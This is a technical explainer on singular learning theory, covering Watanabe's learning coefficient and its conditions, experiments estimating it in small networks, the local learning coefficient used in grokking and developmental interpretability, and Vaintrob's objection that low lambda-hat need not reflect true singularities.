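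Algebraic geometers reach the same number through integrals. For a constant prior, *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) defines $\lambda$ near a point as the value of $s$ at which the integral of $K^{-s}$ around that point stops being finite. For the cross, the integral of $|a|^{-2s}|b|^{-2s}$ is finite only if $s<\frac12$, so $\lambda=\frac12$.

The marginal likelihood follows from the volume. Since $e^{-nK}$ is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and negligible where $K$ is well above $1/n$, $\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$ is roughly proportional to $V(1/n)$, and so to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. The negative logarithm of this last expression is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$.

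### The theorems and their conditions

Watanabe's theorems turn this sketch into results about real samples. They assume that:

- $K$ is analytic on an open set containing all the allowed parameters;
- the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded, and the prior is positive somewhere on $W_0$;
- the truth is realisable, meaning that some $w_0$ gives $p(x|w_0)=q(x)$.

A weaker condition can replace the last one. Let $f(x,w)=\log p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)$, where $w_0$ is now a best parameter, and let $K(w)$ be the mean of $f(x,w)$. Watanabe requires a constant $c$ with $\mathbb E[f^2]\le cK(w)$ for every $w$, so that the noise in the log likelihood ratio is small wherever its mean is small. This condition also holds when the truth is unrealisable but regular for the model. If the truth is both unrealisable and singular, the condition can fail, and the free energy then behaves differently.

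Under these conditions,

$$F_n = -\sum_i\log p(X_i|w_0) + \lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $O_p(1)$ is a random term that stays bounded as $n$ grows. For a realisable truth, the expected Bayes generalisation error is $\lambda/n$ plus terms that shrink faster. A regular model has $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, which gives back BIC and $d/(2n)$. Lin (2011), in *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*, notes that the proof of the free energy theorem does not need resolution of singularities, which comes in only when one wants to calculate $\lambda$ and $m$.

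If the true function is zero, the tanh network's penalty at $n=10{,}000$ is $\frac12\log n-\log\log n$, or about 2.4, compared with about 9.2 for a regular model with two parameters. Both figures leave out the bounded term. The expected generalisation errors are $1/(2n)$ and $1/n$ to leading order. Watanabe calculated in 2000 that the error, if it has such an expansion, is $\lambda/n-(m-1)/(n\log n)$. The second term shrinks only slowly relative to the first, and here it still reduces the network's leading-order error by about a fifth. If the true $ab$ is not zero, $\lambda$ returns to 1 and the network has the same penalty as the regular model, up to the bounded term.

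The posterior also has a limit, but not a normal one. If we ignore noise, the posterior density of $t=nK(w)$ approaches a gamma density, proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}e^{-t}$. So $K(w)$ is typically of size $\lambda/n$, even though $w$ stays spread out along $W_0$.

Since $\lambda$ depends on the unknown truth, no one can read it off the architecture. The values that Wei and Lau collect for networks with one hidden layer show how widely it varies:

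| Model | Parameters | Regular value $d/2$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, 15 hidden units, true function zero | 30 | 15 | 1.93 |
| tanh, 280 hidden units, true function zero | 560 | 280 | 8.36 |
| Reduced rank regression, 5 inputs, 2 outputs | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Reduced rank regression, 19 inputs, 16 outputs | 560 | 280 | 152 |

In the last row, the product of the two matrices has $16\times19=304$ entries, and half of that is 152, so the reduction comes entirely from different pairs of matrices having the same product. The reduction is much larger for the 280 tanh units, because the true distribution can be represented without any of them.

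When the truth needs some hidden units but not others, Watanabe has an upper bound. For a network with $M$ inputs, $N$ outputs and $H$ hidden units, of which the truth needs $H_0$,

$$\lambda\le\tfrac12\{H_0(M+N+1)+(H-H_0)\min(M+1,N)\}.$$

Each needed unit adds at most half its parameter count to the learning coefficient, and a surplus unit usually adds much less. The bound can be very loose, and it gives 140 for the 280 tanh units.

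### Why λ is at most d/2, and when it is not

If a true parameter $w_0$ lies in the interior of the parameter set and the prior is positive there, both $K$ and its gradient are zero at $w_0$, so $K(w)\le C|w-w_0|^2$ nearby for some constant $C$. For small $t$, the region $K<t$ then contains a ball of radius $\sqrt{t/C}$, whose volume is proportional to $t^{d/2}$. The region is at least as large as this ball, so $\lambda\le d/2$.

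If the second-derivative matrix has rank $r<d$, the inequality is strict. Because $K$ cannot be negative, it grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance in the $d-r$ flat directions, so the region extends at least a constant multiple of $t^{1/4}$ in those directions. Each flat direction therefore adds at most $\frac14$ to $\lambda$ instead of $\frac12$, so $\lambda\le(d+r)/4$. For the tanh network at the crossing, $d=2$ and $r=0$, and the bound equals the exact value, $\frac12$.

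Non-identifiability alone does not lower $\lambda$. The mean that goes twice round the circle has two true parameters, but $K$ is an ordinary quadratic at each, so $\lambda=\frac12=d/2$. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, similarly proves that for networks with power activations, $\lambda$ and $m$ keep their usual values if the set of functions crosses itself at the truth but the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has full rank at every true parameter. If the rank drops at a true parameter, $\lambda$ is lower.

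The upper bound of $d/2$ on $\lambda$ depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(w)}$, is zero exactly where the Fisher matrix is degenerate, so it removes the extra probability that a positive prior puts near the singularities. Near the crossing of the tanh network, $\sqrt{\det I}$ behaves like $|a||b|^3$. The exponents $h$ therefore rise from 0 to 1 and 3, the two ratios become 1 and 2, and $\lambda$ goes back up to 1. Watanabe proves that $\lambda\ge d/2$ under Jeffreys' prior, with equality for three-layer perceptrons that contain the true distribution, and concludes that this prior helps in choosing a model but not in predicting. It can't be used for ReLU networks or reduced rank regression, where the determinant is zero everywhere.

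### Why maximum likelihood can do worse

Bayesian prediction and maximum likelihood have the same leading error, $d/(2n)$, in a regular model. Their leading errors differ in a singular model because maximum likelihood selects whichever of the many true parameters best fits the noise.

For example, in the tanh network with a true function of zero, the best $a$ for each fixed $b$ fits whatever part of the noise resembles $\tanh(bx)$. This adds $Z(b)^2/(2n)$ to the generalisation error, where $Z(b)$ is approximately standard normal. If $b$ were fixed in advance, the average increase would be $1/(2n)$, the same as for Bayes. Maximum likelihood also chooses the $b$ with the largest $Z(b)^2$, so its average error is larger. Bayesian prediction averages over values of $b$ instead of choosing one.

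Watanabe derives the general version, in which the excess loss is proportional to the largest squared value of a Gaussian process over the true parameters. The training loss falls by as much as the true loss rises. The comparison is with the exact Bayesian average, which no one can compute for a large network.

### The experiments of 2020

Murfet and colleagues tested parts of this theory on small networks. In one experiment, inputs with three coordinates passed through one or five hidden ReLU layers of five units each, and then through two final layers with 18 weights between them. Another network of the same architecture with random weights generated the data, so the truth was realisable. They trained the network by gradient descent to a single best parameter, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Then they froze the early layers and sampled either the last layer or the last two from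 their posterior. Finally they plotted average generalisation error against $1/n$ and measured the slope, for which lower is better:

| Early hidden layers | Activation between final layers | Sampling last two layers | Sampling last layer | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9.71 | 6.41 | 10.71 |
| 5 | none | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| 1 | ReLU | 3.12 | 3.15 | 5.34 |
| 5 | ReLU | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.98 |

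Sampling beat the point estimate every time, by about 10% to more than half. The Laplace approximation did terribly, with slopes above 1,000 when applied to the last layer and infinite slopes when applied to the last two. These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because Murfet and colleagues had expected the last-layer version to be sound. Something besides the singularity of the final two layers must have caused that version to fail.

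None of this tests the formula $\lambda/n$, which concerns a posterior over all the weights. Murfet and colleagues make this clearer in the published version of 2022, where they point out that sampling only the last layers is not full Bayesian prediction. They add that, as far as they know, experiments had confirmed $\lambda/n$ only for reduced rank regression.

Their other experiment estimated $\lambda$ itself. The network had two inputs, five hidden ReLU units and 21 parameters, so $\lambda$ would be 10.5 if the model were regular. The true functions used three, four or five of the units. When the likelihood is raised to a power $\beta<1$ before forming the posterior, the posterior mean of the negative log likelihood is about a constant plus $\lambda/\beta$, so the slope of this mean against $1/\beta$ estimates $\lambda$. With 1,000 data points the estimates were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56. Murfet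 and colleagues took the rise to confirm that a more complex truth has a higher $\lambda$, but the rise is only about as large as the standard deviation of the first estimate.

The size of the estimates is a bigger problem. When the truth uses all five units, the true parameters form a smooth surface of dimension 5. If $K$ were quadratic across that surface, $\lambda$ would be $(21-5)/2=8$. Murfet and colleagues concluded from their estimate of 0.56 that $K$ is not quadratic there. The 2022 version repeats this conclusion and misprints the regular value as 10.75.

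An estimate of 0.56 cannot be right, however. If the input weights and hidden biases are held fixed near their true values, the model is a linear regression on a constant and the outputs of five hidden units. These six functions are linearly independent, because each unit bends along a different line inside the input square. So $K$ is quadratic in at least six directions, the volume $V(t)$ shrinks at least as fast as $t^3$, and $\lambda$ is at least 3. Letting the input weights and hidden biases vary too raises the count to 16 independent directions, which makes $\lambda$ exactly 8. For networks with power activations, Graziani proves that at full rank $\lambda$ is likewise half the difference between the number of parameters and the number of continuous symmetries. The estimation must be at fault, perhaps because the sampler explored too little of the posterior. The experiment should therefore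 not count as support for the theorem that $\lambda$ can be far below $d/2$, though the theorem does not depend on it.

### True parameters close to a singularity

A remaining objection is that the truth almost never lies exactly on a singularity. The true output weight of a nearly useless hidden unit is probably 0.001 rather than 0. For any such fixed truth, the tanh network has $\lambda=1$ and the singularity has no effect in the large-sample limit.

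In 2002, Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, answered by letting the truth approach the singularity as the sample grows. Their learner is

$$y=\sum_{j=1}^N a\,b_j\,e_j(x)+\text{noise},$$

with orthonormal functions $e_j$. The true parameters are $a_0/\sqrt n$ and $b_0$, so the Kullback–Leibler distance from the singularities to the truth is $c/n$, with $c=a_0^2\|b_0\|^2/2$. At that distance the data can only just tell the truth from zero, however large $n$ is. The natural rival is the regular model with one free weight $w_j$ in place of each product $ab_j$, whose error is $N/(2n)$.

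Write the singular learner's error as $C/(2n)$. For $N\ge2$, $C=1$ when the truth is exactly zero, whatever $N$ is, and $C$ tends to $N$ as the truth moves away. In between, the result depends on the dimension:

- for $N=2$, $C$ exceeds 2 once $|a_0|\,\|b_0\|$ is above 2.8, so the singular learner is worse than the regular one;
- for $N=3$, it is worse only between 3.8 and 6.8;
- for $N\ge4$, it is better at every distance.

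Watanabe and Amari computed the curves numerically for $N$ up to 6. For larger distances they derived $C\approx N-(N-1)(N-3)/(a_0^2\|b_0\|^2)$, where the correction changes sign at $N=3$. The correction arises because a smooth prior on $a$ and $b$ gives the products $ab_j$ a density that grows without limit near zero, which pulls them towards zero. With many dimensions, this pull removes more noise than signal.

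In a regular model, the training error is on average as far below zero as the generalisation error is above it, and AIC relies on this symmetry to estimate generalisation error from training error. Near a singularity the symmetry fails, so AIC's usual correction is wrong.

This answers the objection for truths within a distance of order $1/n$, in one simple model. If the truth stays fixed while $n$ grows, $c$ grows too and the advantage fades. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, describes the change by dividing the parameter space into regions. If region $k$ has best parameter $w_k$ and learning coefficient $\lambda_k$, then

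$$F_n\approx\min_k\{nL(w_k)+\lambda_k\log n\},$$

where $L$ is the average log loss, and the posterior concentrates on the region that attains the minimum. Suppose the true tanh function is not zero but lies at a distance of 0.0001 from it. At $n=10{,}000$, staying near the cross costs 1 unit of fit and saves about 6.8 in penalty, once the $\log\log n$ term is included, so the posterior stays there. At a million data points the cost is 100 and the saving about 9.5, and the posterior has moved to the true parameters. A singularity can thus govern learning for a long time before the data rule it out, although *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that in realistic learning the degeneracy is much stronger than singularities alone would predict.

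## Whether singularities explain the behaviour of large trained networks

Alignment researchers took up singular learning theory because it might help them understand the inside of a trained network. Two networks can have equally low training loss and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs because they learned different algorithms. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives this as the reason why it matters for safety which solution training finds. If the degeneracy around a trained network reflects the algorithm it has learned, measuring degeneracy during training might show when the algorithm changes, even if the loss hardly moves.

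Much of this work began with Daniel Murfet's group in Melbourne. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet said the group had spent three or four years finding out what they could learn about deep learning from the theory. The resulting research programme, developmental interpretability, studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. Its best-known result, summarised in Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), comes from Hoogland and colleagues. They estimated degeneracy throughout the training of transformers, the architecture behind language models, and used the changes to divide training into stages. Many of the stages coincided with interpretable changes in the network's computation or behaviour.

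### Measuring one trained network

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes a whole model together with a true distribution. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to a single trained network $w^*$ by applying the volume definition of $\lambda$ inside a small ball around $w^*$, with loss measured relative to that of $w^*$. The resulting exponent, $\lambda(w^*)$, is the local learning coefficient.

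No one can compute that volume directly for a large network. The estimate $\hat\lambda$ ("lambda-hat") relies on the gamma limit described earlier, in which the posterior average of $nK(w)$ is about $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues define

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\mathbb E_w L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $L_n$ is the average training loss and $w$ has a density proportional to

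$$\exp\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\}.$$

The factor $\beta$ flattens the posterior, and the term with $\gamma$ keeps $w$ near $w^*$. If the loss is quadratic and the $\gamma$ term is weak, each of the $d$ directions adds $\frac12$ to $\hat\lambda$, for a total of $d/2$.

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, started at $w^*$. Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of data, moves slightly downhill, pulls back a little towards $w^*$, and adds Gaussian noise. After discarding the early steps, one averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at $w^*$, and multiplies the difference by $n/\log n$.

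Lau and colleagues tested the estimate on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and for which Miki Aoyagi had calculated exact values of $\lambda$. The estimate was accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including when ordinary training had found $w^*$. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, under different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower $\hat\lambda$ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. No one knows the true $\lambda$ of a ResNet, so they compared values only between networks that differed in one setting.

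### A measurement of grokking

In grokking, a network reaches almost perfect training accuracy early, but does badly on new examples for a long time before abruptly improving on them. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) measured $\hat\lambda$ during this process. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units and the activation $z^2$ on addition modulo 53, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

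Training accuracy saturated almost at once. $\hat\lambda$ rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on held-out examples climbed sharply. Although the estimate used only training data, its curve resembled that of the held-out loss. Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the second-derivative matrix, a standard measure of curvature. The trace and $\hat\lambda$ moved together until the network had generalised. After that, the trace rose while $\hat\lambda$ kept falling until it levelled off.

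Cullen and colleagues propose that training moves from a memorising region with a high learning coefficient to a generalising region with a lower one. Taken at face value, their formulas put the two solutions in the opposite order. For a generic generalising solution with $K$ hidden units and modulus $p$, they derive $\lambda = K(3p-1)/2$, which is 80,896 here. Their formula for memorisation gives at most $pK/2$, or 27,136, because it treats the input weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. The order could reverse if the final network effectively used fewer than about a third of its units, a kind of exception they allow for. They also found that the final $\hat\lambda$ grows linearly with both $p$ and $K$, as the formula for generalising solutions predicts.

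### Three gaps between the theorems and trained networks

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian posteriors, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. Calculating $\hat\lambda$ doesn't assume that training is Bayesian, because the sampling starts only once a network exists. But anyone who cites a low $\hat\lambda$ to explain why training ended where it did is making that assumption. Cullen and colleagues cite 2017 work in which noisy gradient descent with a constant step size approximates sampling from a flattened posterior, but they add that a complete theoretical link is still missing. Levine likewise calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The ResNet18 results are consistent with such a link, but they are correlations.

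ReLU networks can violate the assumption that $K$ is analytic. One response is to calculate ReLU cases separately, as Aoyagi did in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025). Another is to extend the analytic theory to activations closer to those used in practice. Kurumadani proves upper bounds on $\lambda$ for networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of analytic activations, including swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. Neither approach covers deep ReLU networks in general.

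Almost certainly, no setting of the weights exactly reproduces the true distribution of text or images. Lau and colleagues avoid requiring an exact match by measuring loss relative to $w^*$, whose own loss need not be the lowest possible. They still need Watanabe's weaker condition on the noise in the log likelihood ratio, which they assume rather than prove for the networks they measure.

### Vaintrob's objection

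The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who has used $\hat\lambda$ in experiments on modular addition, accepts the measurements but disputes what they measure. Vaintrob first made this argument in October 2025, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*.

An exact singularity is unstable. In the one-unit tanh network, for example, any non-zero true function brings $\lambda$ back to 1. More generally, Vaintrob points out that loss functions that are singular in a non-trivial way form a set of measure zero. If a network represents its target only approximately, for instance by building a polynomial out of sigmoids, its loss resembles a singular one but the theorems don't guarantee that the singularity's $\lambda$ applies in the limit.

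The second premise is about the order of limits. The theorems fix the number of parameters and let the data grow without bound, but real networks have enormous numbers of parameters. Vaintrob says that in the worst case the amount of data needed before the limit applies is exponential in some power of the parameter count.

If both premises hold, a low $\hat\lambda$ means that the loss rises very slowly in many directions, but the cause need not be a singularity. Directions with small, non-zero effects on the loss would look the same if those effects were too weak to detect with $n$ data points.

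Vaintrob grants that worst cases often do not occur in practice, and so offers two examples. One is modular addition, where a calculation from statistical physics, confirmed by experiment, gives the leading term of the free energy. The calculation assumes that each neuron draws its weights independently from a fixed distribution, so the free energy grows with the number of neurons. The coefficient of the leading term is a numerical integral, whereas singular learning theory predicts a rational number.

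The other example is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones, as in the fine-tuning method LoRA. The matrix's singular values (in the linear-algebra sense of "singular") measure how strongly it acts in different directions. In trained networks they fall off gradually, with the $i$-th largest roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Applying the theory would require setting the small values to zero and treating the others as large. But no clear gap separates the two groups, and more of the small values become detectable as $n$ grows. Vaintrob reports that the singular approximation gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but omits most of the derivation.

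Watanabe and Amari's 2002 work partly answers the first premise by showing that a singularity can affect learning even when the true distribution is only close to it. This argument works well for one nearly useless unit, but less well for a matrix with thousands of singular values at every distance from zero.

### The network that learns zero

In 2026 Vaintrob tested the second premise on an exactly singular network. The network in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* has one input, 128 tanh units, one output and no biases, and therefore 256 parameters. The inputs are normally distributed and the true function is zero.

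Vaintrob took $\lambda$ to be 64. Setting all 128 output weights to zero leaves the 128 input weights free, which gives an upper bound of $(256-128)/2=64$, and Vaintrob believed that the intersections of such families did not lower it. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in a comment that the true value is much lower. Watanabe made the same correction by email, and Vaintrob conceded the error.

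Aoyagi and Watanabe had published the exact value in 2005. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates it for $H$ hidden units:

$$\lambda = \frac{H+s^2+s}{4s+2}, \qquad s=\lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor.$$

For $H=128$, $s$ is 11 and $\lambda=260/46\approx5.65$.

The reason is in the Taylor series of tanh, which contains only odd powers. The network's output is

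$$\sum_{h}a_h\tanh(b_hx)=\sum_{k\ge1}c_k\Big(\sum_h a_hb_h^{2k-1}\Big)x^{2k-1}.$$

If all the input weights $b_h$ are fairly small, the coefficients of high powers are tiny whatever the output weights are, and only the first few need to cancel. Kurumadani describes the trade-off as a budget of 128, the number of input weights, of which successive coefficients use 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first eleven use 121, and the remaining 7 covers $7/23$ of the twelfth. Half of $11\tfrac{7}{23}$ is about 5.65.

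How much data does the limit need? Vaintrob expands the output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under a normal input distribution. Because tanh is smooth, the squared coefficients fall quickly, roughly like $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$ for the $k$-th polynomial, and only odd $k$ occur. A component whose squared size is well below $1/n$ has no noticeable effect on the fit to $n$ data points. That leaves about $(\log n)^2/(2\pi^2)$ detectable components, each of which adds at most $\frac12$ to $\hat\lambda$. So, ignoring constant factors,

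$$\hat\lambda\lesssim\frac{(\log n)^2}{4\pi^2}, \qquad\text{and reaching }\lambda\text{ requires}\qquad \log n\gtrsim2\pi\sqrt\lambda.$$

With $\lambda=64$ this gives about $7\times10^{21}$ data points. With the correct 5.65 it gives about 3 million.

Three million is a lower bound, and the true requirement is probably far higher. The value 5.65 comes from a region where the input weights have size about $n^{-1/46}$, at which the twelfth coefficient stops mattering. At 3 million data points $n^{-1/46}$ is still 0.72, so the weights have hardly shrunk. It falls to one half only at $2^{46}$ data points, about 70 trillion. For a general width, this takes $2^{4s+2}$ data points, which is exponential in the square root of the width. The correction therefore invalidates Vaintrob's figure, but the main point still holds for this network, since 256 parameters are enough to make the limit unreachable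 in practice.

Vaintrob also sampled $\hat\lambda$ for this network over a range of $n$. The estimate grew roughly as the square of $\log n$ instead of staying constant, as expected from the count of detectable components. Vaintrob warns that this kind of sampling is notoriously finicky.

Gerraty replied that the argument depends on $\lambda$ growing with width. But $\lambda$ stops growing once a two-layer linear network is wide enough, and Aoyagi's results show the same for linear networks followed by a softmax and for some ReLU networks. In these cases, the lower bound on the amount of data stays constant as width increases. Vaintrob had already made an exception for highly symmetric tasks on linear networks. The ReLU case matters more, because Vaintrob's exponential estimate requires an analytic activation, and the post notes that the components fall off less steeply for ReLU.

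### Exact symmetries and their size

Some degeneracies come from the architecture, and no change in the data can remove them. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, for example, is exact whatever the true function is, so the first premise does not apply to it. Vaintrob acknowledges such symmetries but says their effect is small compared with the degeneracy found in experiments.

For rescaling this is right. Consider a ReLU network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units, 10 outputs and no biases. It has $100\times50+50\times10=5{,}500$ weights, so a regular model of the same size would have $\lambda=2{,}750$. Each hidden unit has one direction of rescaling. If $K$ is quadratic in all the others, then

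$$\lambda=\frac{5{,}500-50}{2}=2{,}725,$$

a reduction of less than 1%. The grokking network has a similar symmetry. It has 162,816 weights, and the predicted 80,896 is only 512 below half that number, or $\frac12$ for each hidden unit.

Other stable degeneracies can be larger. Suppose all the inputs are positive, as pixel brightness is, and one unit's incoming weights are all clearly negative. That unit outputs zero on every input, and still does after any small change to its weights. Its 110 weights add nothing to the local learning coefficient, whereas those of a working unit add 54.5, so ten such dead units would lower the coefficient from 2,725 to 2,180. When two weight matrices multiply with no activation between them, symmetry alone can remove almost half of the coefficient, as in the reduced rank regression whose $\lambda$ is 152 instead of 280. Explaining a low $\hat\lambda$ in this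 way would require finding the dead units or matrix products in the network.

### Low λ-hat without a singularity

Watanabe argues that singularities keep their importance in wide networks. The paper compares two ways of learning the zero function with tanh units. In one, the input weights are random and fixed, and the learner fits only the output weights, which makes the model regular. In the other, the learner fits both layers and the model is singular. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the leading generalisation error is $500{,}000/n$ with fixed input weights and at most about $13{,}737/n$ with learned ones. The singular model has twice as many adjustable parameters and less than a thirtieth of the error. (With a single output and many inputs, the bound is too loose to show any advantage.)

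This counters the view that singularities stop mattering as networks grow, but not Vaintrob's second premise, because the theorem still requires $n$ to be much larger than the width and leaves out terms that vanish only in the limit. Watanabe also proves that, for every $n$ and every true distribution, learning both layers gives a free energy no higher than the average with fixed input weights. That proof uses only Jensen's inequality and would hold without any singularity.

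Watanabe's regular model supports Vaintrob's view of $\hat\lambda$. With one input, one output and 128 fixed tanh units, the model's $\lambda$ is $128/2=64$, the value that Vaintrob wrongly gave the full network. In Watanabe's formula for the model's error, each eigenvalue $\nu$ of the Fisher matrix contributes in proportion to $n\nu/(n\nu+1)$, so an eigenvalue far below $1/n$ adds almost nothing. With Vaintrob's normally distributed inputs, $\hat\lambda$ at 3 million data points would therefore be at most about 5.65. Since the model is regular, this shows that a $\hat\lambda$ far below $d/2$ is not by itself evidence of a singularity.

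Vaintrob and the developers of $\hat\lambda$ agree that it is a useful measure of a trained network's effective complexity, and that parameter counts and curvature cannot replace it. Comparing two ResNets or following one network through grokking does not depend on what causes the degeneracy. The cause matters when someone uses $\hat\lambda$ to estimate $\lambda$, for example to predict how a network would behave with a hundred times more data. If a singularity is responsible and $n$ is large enough, $\hat\lambda$ should level off as $n$ grows, apart from a slowly vanishing correction when the multiplicity exceeds 1. If weak but non-zero effects are responsible, $\hat\lambda$ should keep rising as more of them become detectable. Vaintrob says that it does not level off in the networks of interest, but in the two posts, only the measurements on the 256-parameter network test this.
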